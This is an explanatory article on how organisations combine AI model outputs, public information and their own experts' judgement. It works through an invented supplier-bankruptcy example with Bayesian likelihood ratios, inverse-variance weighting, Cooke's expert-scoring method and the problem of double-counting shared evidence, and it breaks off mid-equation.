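# How organisations weigh AI outputs and public information against their own experts' judgement

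## The decision and its three sources of evidence

Organisations make many decisions, such as whom to hire or which supplier to keep, on incomplete evidence. That evidence used to come from their own staff and from public information. Software that predicts outcomes or writes analysis now supplies part of it too. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms actively use AI.

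Such a decision can draw on three sources. An internal expert is someone in the organisation with trained judgement and knowledge of its circumstances, such as a credit analyst or an engineer. Model output is any score, forecast, recommendation or text that an AI system supplies for the decision. Public information is outside material, such as news, company filings and web pages, that nobody in the organisation has checked. The sources often disagree, and someone then has to decide how much weight to give each, usually long before anyone can find out which was right.

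### A supplier that may go bankrupt

In an invented example, a manufacturer must decide whether to renew a large contract with its only supplier of an essential component. If it renews and the supplier goes bankrupt within the next twelve months, production stops. If it moves the work to a rival supplier, it pays more, and the move may prove unnecessary.

The purchasing director has to choose. The manufacturer's own credit analyst, who has dealt with the supplier for years, warns that it is heading for bankruptcy. A predictive model gives the supplier a high risk score. A press article reports that the supplier has been paying its own vendors late.

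The director also knows that about 10 out of every 100 comparable suppliers go bankrupt in a given year. This 10% is the base rate, the frequency of an event in a comparable group before anybody looks at the particular case. All the evidence points towards bankruptcy, so the director should start at 10% and raise the estimate by an amount that depends on how good each source is.

Whether the supplier fails is a question with a ground truth, a correct answer against which the manufacturer can score the analyst and the model in a year's time. The scores are less reliable when the manufacturer's own decision affects the outcome. If it takes its business elsewhere, the lost revenue may itself bankrupt the supplier and make the analyst's warning look better than it was. A bank that refuses a loan has a worse problem, because it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

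The renewal has no such simple ground truth, because whether it was the right choice depends on the rival's price and how much risk the manufacturer was willing to take, as well as on what happened to the supplier.

### What each source contributes and how it fails

The analyst's advantage is access to facts that no database holds. She may know that the supplier's finance director has stopped returning calls, or that the company asked for payment up front in the spring. In the World Economic Forum opinion piece *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the company executive Tony Bader argues that competitive advantage often comes from noticing things such as a local oddity or a risk that past data do not yet show.

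Experts can misjudge because their attention is limited. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) takes this point from the organisation theorists Herbert Simon and James March, who saw limited attention as a reason to divide up decision work. An analyst with eighty suppliers to watch looks closely at only a few. If she missed a bankruptcy last year, she may overestimate the risk of another, and a colleague with the same file might reach a different view. Experts' interests can also bias them, since a buyer who negotiated a contract will not want to hear that it was a mistake. The consultancy Deloitte cites a 2023 study by the software company Oracle in which 85% of business leaders regretted or questioned decisions they had made. Regret is a poor measure of error, though, because a sound decision can turn out badly.

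Public information includes things that no employee could tell the organisation, such as court records, the supplier's published accounts and complaints from the supplier's other customers. But accounts cover a period that ended months ago, and the press article may be based on one angry vendor's claims. "Unchecked" means only that the organisation has not confirmed the material, so even an entirely accurate court record counts as public information until somebody confirms it. Deloitte observes that leaders rarely question where their information comes from or whether they can trust it. However, in the Oracle study, 72% of leaders said that the volume of data and their lack of trust in it had stopped them from making any decision at all.

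Two very different kinds of model output are called "AI". One is a predictive score, a number that a statistical model computes from a fixed list of inputs. To build a model that scores supplier risk, developers collect data on several thousand past suppliers, including their debts, cash, payment history and whether they failed. They then fit the model so that the suppliers that failed tend to receive high scores. Identical inputs normally produce identical scores. Because the model makes the same kind of prediction repeatedly, the manufacturer can check its predictions against what happened by counting how many of the suppliers that scored high last year went bankrupt.

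When a score fails, the cause is usually its data. Roy (2026), an analyst at S&P Global's 451 Research, warns that missing, noisy or biased data make a model's results unreliable, and that many decisions need current data, which are hard to get. For example, a score based on last year's accounts does not reflect a loan that the bank called in last week. A model fitted to data from years of cheap credit may also do badly once interest rates rise, even if it did well before.

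A language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, produces text. Its developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, then adjust it to give useful answers. Asked about the supplier, it writes several paragraphs on debt, the state of the industry and perhaps the terms of the contract. It can do this without a tool built for the question, and that breadth is much of the appeal. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) quotes Brian Elliott of the workplace research company Charter, who calls AI "great at summaries and high-level answers". He thinks this suits leaders better than it suits their staff, whose work depends on details that AI handles less well.

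Errors in such text are harder to spot than errors in a score. An invented figure can appear beside a correct one and look just as plausible, and a small change in the wording of the question can change the answer. If the text gives a 70% chance of bankruptcy, that number was generated along with the rest of the text and may not match any measured frequency. Whether to trust such stated confidence is a separate problem. When the system searches the web, its answer also partly restates public information.

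### Weight and authority

A source's weight is how far it moves the final judgement, while authority is the right to settle the decision. In the supplier case, the purchasing director has the authority. The analyst, the score and the article can only have weight, and any of them might turn out to have none.

An organisation can measure how much weight its staff give an AI's output by recording their judgement before and after they see it. In the experiment behind *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers judging images first recorded their own choice, then saw a recommendation from an AI model they knew to be right 85% of the time, and then recorded a final choice. When a worker sees the recommendation first and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether it changed the worker's choice. A manufacturer that shows its analyst the risk score before she has formed a view may likewise never learn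 how much weight the score carries in its decisions.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) defines authority by who may turn a recommendation into a consequential decision, and treats it as specific to each action. The analyst might be free to put a supplier on a watch list but have no say over its contract. Trust is separate from authority. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that employees may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust its advice without accepting its right to determine what they do.

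In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew a version of this distinction. They separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the influence that comes from having the information and the practical ability to shape the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems, which can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep the formal sign-off.

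Suppose 256 people apply for a job. A model ranks them, and a hiring manager interviews the top 8 and picks one. The manager may choose any of the eight or reject them all, and nobody reviews the choice. The manager therefore has all the authority, even though the model's ranking has already excluded 248 applicants.

Narrowing 256 candidates to 8 takes five halvings, and narrowing 8 to 1 takes three. By this rough measure, which treats every applicant as equally likely to get the job at the start, the model has done five eighths of the selecting. A different manager could only choose from the same eight candidates, whereas a different model could change all eight.

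*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes three designs for a hiring process, each using more AI than the last. In the first, no AI ranking eliminates candidates. In the second, staff still hold a selection meeting, but they start from the AI ranking instead of independent human assessments. In the third, a cut-off in the AI ranking alone determines who gets an interview. A hiring manager makes the final choice in all three, so an outsider who saw only that step could not tell the designs apart.

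A model can also shape a choice without removing anyone from the list. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) analyses a manager who sees only the features of an application that an algorithm selects. It assumes that the algorithm's designer and the manager want the same thing, so this kind of influence does not require a conflict of interest or bad faith.

The manager's judgement still matters because the interviews yield information that the ranking lacks, though only about the eight applicants interviewed and not the other 248. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) shows that such information changes the value of the ranking tool. An employer who has only the ranking always benefits from a more accurate one. When the employer also uses its own information, the benefits of greater accuracy are less clear, and some measures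 of welfare can even fall.

Job seekers seem to care more about whether a human makes the final decision than about whether AI screens candidates first. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) had respondents choose between hypothetical hiring processes with differing features. They were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a process in which AI makes suggestions and a human decides than one in which AI decides alone. When AI screens the candidates and a human then decides, the gain was 25.7 points. The three-point difference is statistically solid but small, considering how much less the human has left to decide after a screening. Cutting the error rate from 30% to 10% raised the likelihood by 28.5 points, about as much as having a human make the final decision.

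The same thing could happen to the manufacturer. If its software had dropped every supplier with a high risk score before drawing up the renewal list, the director would still have had full authority over the list, but this supplier would not have been on it and nobody would have asked the analyst.

### How often AI informs decisions and how often it makes them

The best recent figures come from British finance. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority asked 105 firms detailed questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those firms use agents to support decisions, 46% let them act within predefined rules, 22% have agents that need human approval for certain actions, and only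 2% have agents with broad autonomy. The categories overlap because one firm can run several sorts of agent.

EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports on a survey by the accountancy firm EY and Oxford Economics, in which 41% of 1,754 senior business and government leaders said their agents could make or approve material business decisions. That is far above the British regulators' 2%, probably in large part because the questions differed. An agent that approves payments inside fixed limits would count towards EY's 41%, but the regulators would put it among the 46% that act within rules. So firms seem to hand over bounded decisions fairly often but open-ended ones rarely, at least in a heavily regulated industry.

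In August 2026, Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports the main result, that 32.8% of executives said they trust AI more than their own judgement, compared with 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of individual contributors, meaning staff who manage nobody. The survey shows a clear difference between people who manage others and people who do not, but not between executives and managers. The sample included only 503 executives, so chance could shift their figure by about four points either way.

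Batchelder reports that executives also put AI ahead of a well-informed colleague at more than double the rate of workers, which is directly relevant to what happens to a credit analyst's warning. More executives than workers said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it (81% against 71%), yet executives were 3.3 times as likely to use outputs they doubted. Elliott attributes this to executives being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake.

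As Peck notes, Charter's survey measures the trust that executives report, not whether they follow AI's advice when a decision matters. They may rely on AI less than their answers suggest. A somewhat earlier survey by Yotzov and colleagues, of a different group of executives, found that they used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A high figure also doesn't show that the trust is misplaced. A finance chief may be right to prefer a model's view of a marketing campaign to her own, but she takes a different sort of risk if she prefers it to the view of the marketing chief who spent weeks on the campaign.

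## How much weight a source deserves

The purchasing director starts at the base rate of 10% and has three pieces of evidence that the supplier is heading for bankruptcy. How far each piece should raise the estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the supplier will fail than if it will survive.

Suppose the manufacturer's records show that the analyst warned about 60% of the suppliers that later went bankrupt and about 20% of those that survived. Her warning is then three times as likely for a supplier that fails as for one that survives, so its ratio is 3. Similar records might give the model's high score a ratio of 4 and the press article a ratio of 2.

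### Evidence on a yes-or-no question

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief, is simplest in odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or one failure for every nine survivals. To get the posterior odds (those after the evidence), the director multiplies the prior odds (those before it) by the ratio of each independent piece of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of analyst × ratio of model × ratio of article

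| Evidence | Frequency among suppliers that fail | Frequency among suppliers that survive | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Analyst's warning | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Model's high score | 80% | 20% | 4 | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| Press article | 30% | 15% | 2 | 24 to 9 | 73% |

Counting suppliers gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 comparable suppliers, 100 fail and 900 survive. About 14 of the failures and 5 of the survivors would show all three warning signs, and 14 out of 19 is roughly 73%.

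The ratio differs from a hit rate. An analyst who warned about every supplier would never miss a bankruptcy, but her warnings would have a ratio of 1, so they shouldn't change anyone's estimate. The absence of a warning is also evidence. If the analyst in the example had looked at the supplier and not warned, the ratio would be 40% divided by 80%, or one half, and the three sources together would give odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%.

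The multiplication assumes that the sources are independent given the outcome. Among suppliers that fail, a warning from the analyst must not make a high score or a bad article any more likely, and the same must hold among those that survive. If the analyst warned only because she had read the article, the director would be counting the article twice, and the right answer would be lower than 73%.

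Reliable ratios are also hard to get. A model's developers can estimate its ratio from thousands of past suppliers, whereas the analyst may have seen only five bankruptcies in her career and warned about three. That 60% rate could easily be wrong by 20 points in either direction.

### Numerical estimates

The renewal also depends on how many weeks the rival supplier would need before it could deliver. For numerical estimates like this, the standard rule weights each source by the inverse of its error variance, the average squared size of its errors. The rule assumes that the sources' errors are independent and that no source is biased, meaning none runs too high or too low on average.

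Suppose the analyst estimates 20 weeks and her past errors have a standard deviation of 4 weeks, while a model estimates 12 weeks with a standard deviation of 2. The variances are 16 and 4, so the weights are in the ratio 1/16 to 1/4, or 20% for the analyst and 80% for the model. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 12 = 13.6 weeks. Its standard deviation is about 1.8 weeks, slightly lower than the model's 2, so including the analyst's less precise estimate improved the result.

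The variances should come from measured errors, not from how sure each source sounds. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, notes that weighting experts by their stated variances should work well if those who state small variances are also statistically accurate, but in his data they generally are not. Even measured variances are imprecise when the track record is short, and forecasters have often found that a simple average does as well as carefully estimated weights.

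### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Many decisions come with no track record by which to judge the experts. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised a way to create one, which he called the classical model. The organisers of a study mix the questions they need answered with calibration questions, also called seed questions. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the organisers do or soon will. The organisers then weight the experts by their scores on the calibration questions.

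Questions used to test experts should come from their own field. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) rules out general knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people and their answers don't predict how well they do in their field. The manufacturer might ask its analysts, shortly before the figures come out, what share of invoices each of ten other suppliers paid late last quarter.

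For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one. If she is right about her own uncertainty, about one true answer in ten will fall outside her range. Colson and Cooke calculate that, over ten questions, three or more answers would fall outside such an expert's range only 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time.

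The calibration score is a probability of this kind, between 0 and 1, but it also takes account of where the answers fall inside the range. Her three values create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. With N questions, *p* for each of those expected shares and *s* for the share that actually fell in the bin, the organisers compute

2N × the sum over the bins of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

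and look up how often a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly, using a standard chi-square table. With ten questions, the best possible spread is one, four, four and one. It gives a statistic of 0.89 and a score of 0.83.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so a second score, for information, rewards narrow ones. "Between 5% and 10% of invoices" is more informative than "between 3% and 90%". The information score does not depend on whether the answers were right. According to Cooke, doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the range.

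An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score, and it is zero if her calibration score falls below a cut-off. Within a panel, information scores usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or more, so an expert cannot make up for bad calibration by giving more precise estimates.

Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage that ship-borne species have done in the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions on matters such as fish catches. One scored 0.45, and the worst scored below 0.00000001 despite giving the most informative ranges. Only two experts received any weight, 65% and 35%, and their combined forecast had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for an equal average of all nine.

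That comparison favours the method, because the same 13 questions were used to set the weights and to judge the result. A fairer test uses some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to judge them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) did this for 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of them. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On calibration alone, performance weights did slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

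Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. Averaging the experts' middle values produced errors 1.65 times as large as those from performance weighting, and 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them, which needs no calibration questions. Performance weighting cut the remaining error by only about 12%, and that reduction was measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

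### Objections to Cooke's method

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether performance weights give experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on every question, and whether the weights work on new questions. Cooke claims only that the scores reward honesty over a long run of questions. To test the weights on new questions, Clemen removed one calibration question at a time and found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, hardly better than chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who answered it badly. He split the questions in half instead and reported success in 20 of 26 tests.

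The later result of 42 out of 49 makes Clemen's doubt about new questions less pressing. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that researchers have judged the method by the product of calibration and information, the same formula that sets the weights. This gives the method an advantage even when some questions are held back for testing.

The calibration score also treats the questions as independent. If ten suppliers pay late because one bank has failed, an analyst can be wrong about all ten for the same reason. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated well-calibrated experts answering related questions. In the worst case, 68% of them scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. Calleo also estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information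 as 11 to 13 independent ones. A manufacturer that uses the method should spread its questions across industries and years.

The case for testing experts is stronger than the case for any exact set of weights. In 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, only 87 of about 320 established experts had calibration scores above 0.05. They also cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another correlated with experience and publications but not with performance. An organisation that gives most weight to its most senior analyst may also be mistaking experience for performance.

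### Scoring a model as one more expert

Cooke writes that the expert in the method could be "a computer code", and a model that gives ranges or probabilities can be tested on the same calibration questions as an analyst.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) tried a version of Cooke's method on panels made up only of language models. They replaced his two scores with the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer, averaged over the seed questions. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 90% scores −0.1 on that question, and one that gives it 1% scores −4.6, so confident errors lower a model's average sharply.

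On a hard multiple-choice exam, weighting the answers from a mixed panel of seven models raised the panel's accuracy to 87.8%, from 83.8% with equal averaging. But the best model on its own got 88.0%. Weighting helped mainly by reducing the influence of the weaker models, and it made less difference when all the models were strong.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) compared panels of language models with human panels, including one that had estimated future sea-level rise under Cooke's method. The models' estimates agreed with the humans' on most quantities. In separate tests with known answers, the two leading models' estimates of how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. But the models' plausible ranges contained the truth in only 39% to 80% of cases. Lorenz and Fritz caution that they did not intend these ranges as calibrated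 intervals, so an organisation could not use them as such in Cooke's formula.

Every model on the panel had equal weight for the sea-level questions. If language models were scored alongside humans, a calibration question would be useless if its answer was in the model's training data. Asking about figures that nobody has published yet would avoid this problem, but the organisation would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

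### How people weight advice in practice

Researchers measure the weight that people actually give with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If the analyst first estimates 20 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 12 and settles on 18, she has moved 2 of the 8 weeks towards the model, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its estimate. With the error variances given earlier, the weight should have been 0.8, for a final estimate of 13.6 weeks. The measure is undefined when the advice matches her first estimate, even though agreement ought to make her more confident.

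When two judges are equally accurate, independent and unbiased, each one's estimate should get a weight of 0.5. People often give an adviser's estimate less weight than they should, a habit psychologists call egocentric discounting. One common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own view but not the adviser's.

People don't always discount advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people forecast figures for a city with advice from a company's AI and a personal AI assistant. They put roughly a third of the weight on their own first forecast, which is the right share if all three sources are equally good.

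Liu and Sinchaisri also show that adding a second adviser can lead the first to distort their advice. Suppose the director guesses 12 weeks, a chatbot estimates 10, and the director will average these two figures with an analyst's. If the analyst believes the answer is 14, she must say 20 to bring the average to 14. Her advice is no longer an unbiased estimate, so the inverse-variance rule no longer applies to it.

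### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still forecasts better than a person. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in which lay people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. The findings are compatible because people may trust an algorithm at first and then abandon it after one bad error.

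Some errors damage trust in an AI more than others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge AI as they would judge a person, so failure on an easy task looks like proof of incompetence. In one experiment they showed parents mistakes by a parenting chatbot. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but some were sensible misunderstandings and others were bizarre. The bizarre ones reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the sensible ones did, although most of the chatbot's answers were good. A director who sees the risk model flag an obviously healthy supplier might likewise stop using the model, even though one false alarm barely changes its likelihood ratio.

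How people rate AI advice also depends on which human it is compared with. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on 9 of 10 dimensions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people found a chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing than another member of the public.

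But this preference did not show up in people's behaviour. Participants in the study by Maier and colleagues decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The preference may not have shown up partly because the chatbot and the human advisers suggested almost the same amounts.

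How sure people already are also affects how much weight they give a source, but not in the way Bayes' rule predicts. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people how likely it was that the person in a photograph was over 21, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise their estimates. Under Bayes' rule, a verdict for "over 21" with a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise a 50% estimate by 30 points, to 80%, but a 5% estimate by only 12, to 17%. Participants instead moved most when the AI contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of.

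When the AI agreed with them, participants who already put the chance above about 62% hardly changed their estimates on average. With a ratio of 4, a participant at 62% should have moved to 87%. Many participants did not know how accurate the AI was, so there was no single correct answer for them, but the pattern was the same among those who had its accuracy figures. An analyst who already expects a bankruptcy may similarly treat a high risk score as mere confirmation and ignore it, even if it rests on evidence she has never seen.

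Experts tend to change their judgement less than lay people do in response to algorithmic advice. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), citing Logg and colleagues among others, notes that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among specialists in the field. Kovach and colleagues cite a study of radiologists who gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own first reading.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which took place in a university admissions office. The researchers built two equally accurate models that gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even where the models disagreed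 widely.

The officers had essays and references to read, and the university had introduced the score as a rough aid. Admissions decisions also have no correct answer to check them against, so the experiment cannot show whether the officers were right to give the difference so little weight.

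## When experts and models share the same evidence

The 73% estimate for the supplier depends on the analyst, the model and the press article being independent. Such sources often share evidence, because analysts read the news and developers may feed news stories into a risk model. Information overlap is the share of one source's evidence that another source also contains. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating overlapping sources as independent, which counts the same evidence twice.

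### Counting the press article once

Suppose the model's developers did include the article. The model's ratio of 4 is then the article's 2 multiplied by another 2 from the supplier's accounts and payment history. If the director multiplies by the article's ratio again, the article counts twice. Using the model's ratio alone counts it once and gives odds of 12 to 9, or a probability of 57%.

The analyst may have read the article too. Her ratio of 3 would then be the article's 2 multiplied by only 1.5 from her own knowledge, and the probability would fall to 40%.

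| Who has already used the article | Article | Analyst's other evidence | Model's other evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 to 9 | 73% |
| The model | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| The model and the analyst | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 to 9 | 40% |

All three sources point to bankruptcy in every row, so the director cannot tell from their conclusions whether their evidence overlaps and has to ask what each source is based on. The same is true of two press reports when one copied the other.

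It is hard to establish exactly how much the model and the analyst rely on the same evidence. The model's developers can run it with and without the news data and compare the scores, but the analyst can only guess how worried she would have been if she hadn't seen the article.

### How an informative model can make an expert worse

A perfectly rational person never expects to lose by seeing more evidence, because she can always ignore it. Real experts can lose. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show why by splitting the effect of an AI's advice into two parts:

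improvement in the expert's decisions = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

The marginal value of the advice is what the expert would gain by combining it perfectly with what she already knows. The behavioural penalty is what she loses by combining it imperfectly. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, she does worse with the advice than without it.

The value an AI adds to an expert's judgement can be very different from its value on its own. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. Two flags raise it to 83.1%, provided the doctor and the AI used different evidence. If the AI had analysed the scan the doctor had already read, its flag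 would add very little.

To measure overlap, Amin and colleagues treat the evidence on a question as a large pool of small clues. The overlap, written λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's clues that the expert already has. If the AI has used 100 clues and the expert has seen 70 of them, λ is 0.7. Making the AI more accurate does not necessarily reduce λ. If the AI improves by drawing more clues at random from the same pool, the expert will already have about the same share of the added clues. λ can change when the AI gets a new kind of data or the expert looks at different evidence.

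The expert in their model knows how precise each source is, but she ignores the overlap. Precision is 1 divided by the error variance. Let *p* be the precision of the background knowledge that everyone starts from, *e* the expert's precision, *a* the AI's, and T the sum of all three. Her average squared error is then

1/T + 2λ*a*/T²

The first term is the error she would make if the sources really were independent, and the second is what the overlap adds.

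For example, the analyst might estimate how many weeks a rival supplier needs before it can deliver. Suppose such delays vary around a known average with a standard deviation of 4 weeks, and the errors in her own estimates have the same standard deviation. Combining her estimate with the known average gives her an average squared error of 8. She then sees the estimate of a model with λ = 0.7. The table applies the formulas of Amin and colleagues to three versions of that model, and lower numbers are better.

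| Model's precision compared with the analyst's | Analyst alone | Model alone | Analyst with model, ignoring overlap | Analyst with model, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8.0 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| Equal | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 1.2 times | 8.0 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.1 |

Even the weakest model contains some new information. If the analyst used it perfectly, it would cut her error from 8.0 to 7.8, so its marginal value is about 0.2. But she has already taken most of its evidence into account. She counts that evidence twice and adjusts her estimate too far, which raises her error to 8.2. This behavioural penalty of about 0.4 is larger than the model's marginal value, so she would have done better not to see the model.

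A model as precise as the analyst helps her despite the double counting. The most precise model also helps her, but the manufacturer would do even better using that model alone.

This sequence is typical of moderate overlap. When λ is below one half, most of the AI's evidence is new to the expert, so even a weak AI helps her. Together they outperform either one alone until the AI becomes much more precise than she is.

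When overlap is high (above 0.75 in this example), the expert and the AI never do best together, so whichever is more precise should decide alone. The boundary between middling and high overlap is 1/2 + *e*/(2(*p* + *e*)), so it is higher for experts who add more to the background knowledge.

Amin and colleagues conclude that a steadily improving AI will eventually do better without the expert. This conclusion depends on their assumption that the expert never learns to allow for the overlap between her evidence and the AI's. In the last column of the table, the analyst who does allow for it beats the model alone every time.

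### How far to discount shared evidence

For yes-or-no questions, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out the correct discount. The decision-maker raises each source's likelihood ratio to a power before multiplying, and that power is the source's weight. If *e* and *a* now measure how informative the expert's and the AI's evidence are, the weights are

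expert's weight = (*e* − *a*λ) ÷ (*e* − *a*λ²)

AI's weight = *e*(1 − λ) ÷ (*e* − *a*λ²)

When the two are equally informative, both weights simplify to 1/(1 + λ).

Suppose the analyst's warning and the model's high score each have a ratio of 4, and the analyst already has half of the model's evidence. With λ = 0.5, each source gets a weight of 1/1.5, or two thirds. Four to the power of two thirds is about 2.5, so together they multiply the odds by about 6.3. From the base rate of 10%, that gives a 41% chance of bankruptcy. Either source alone would give 31%, and treating the two as independent would give 64%.

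These weights do not have to add up to 1, unlike those for averaging two numerical estimates. Each source gets a weight of 1 if their evidence does not overlap and one half if it overlaps completely, so two copies of the same evidence count as one. If the AI has all of the expert's evidence and some of its own, the expert's weight falls to zero. The formula assumes that the evidence follows a normal distribution, so it is only an approximation for a simple warning or flag.

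Kong and colleagues also model experts who distrust the AI, and find that distrust can protect an expert who ignores overlap. A weak AI can harm her once λ exceeds 0.5 if she gives its evidence full weight, but only once λ exceeds 0.75 if she gives it half weight. Persuading a sceptical expert to trust a weak model that mostly repeats what she knows could therefore make her judgement worse. When the model is strong and has plenty of new evidence, her scepticism only keeps her from making full use of it.

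Distrust was the bigger problem in ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's answer. In the 2,199 pairs of answers that Kong and colleagues analysed, the AI raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, but workers gave its evidence only about 29% of the weight they should have given it. Workers who used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 85% right, while GPT-4o alone got 88%.

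The measured overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, so the workers had little shared evidence to count twice. Overlap ranged from about 0.20 in mathematics to nearly zero in moral reasoning. The data ruled out the possibility that workers ignore overlap completely, but could not show how well they allow for it.

Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that picked whichever answer, the worker's or the AI's, was more likely to be right. It would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. Workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, whereas the rule used only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question.

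### Radiologists and an AI that reads the same X-ray

An expert and an AI are likely to share more evidence when they examine the same image. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray, so the history, when shown, was private to the radiologists.

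Some radiologists assessed the same patient with and without the AI, which let the researchers see how its prediction changed their judgement. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with those specialists, who could be wrong.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. A statistical combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so each added useful information to the other.

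The average combined gains in some cases with losses in others. AI predictions that gave a condition a very low probability improved radiologists' assessments, while predictions in the uncertain middle range made them worse. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the assessments of those already confident that a condition was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the radiologists' estimates:

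log of final odds = *b* × log of AI's likelihood ratio + *d* × log of radiologist's own odds

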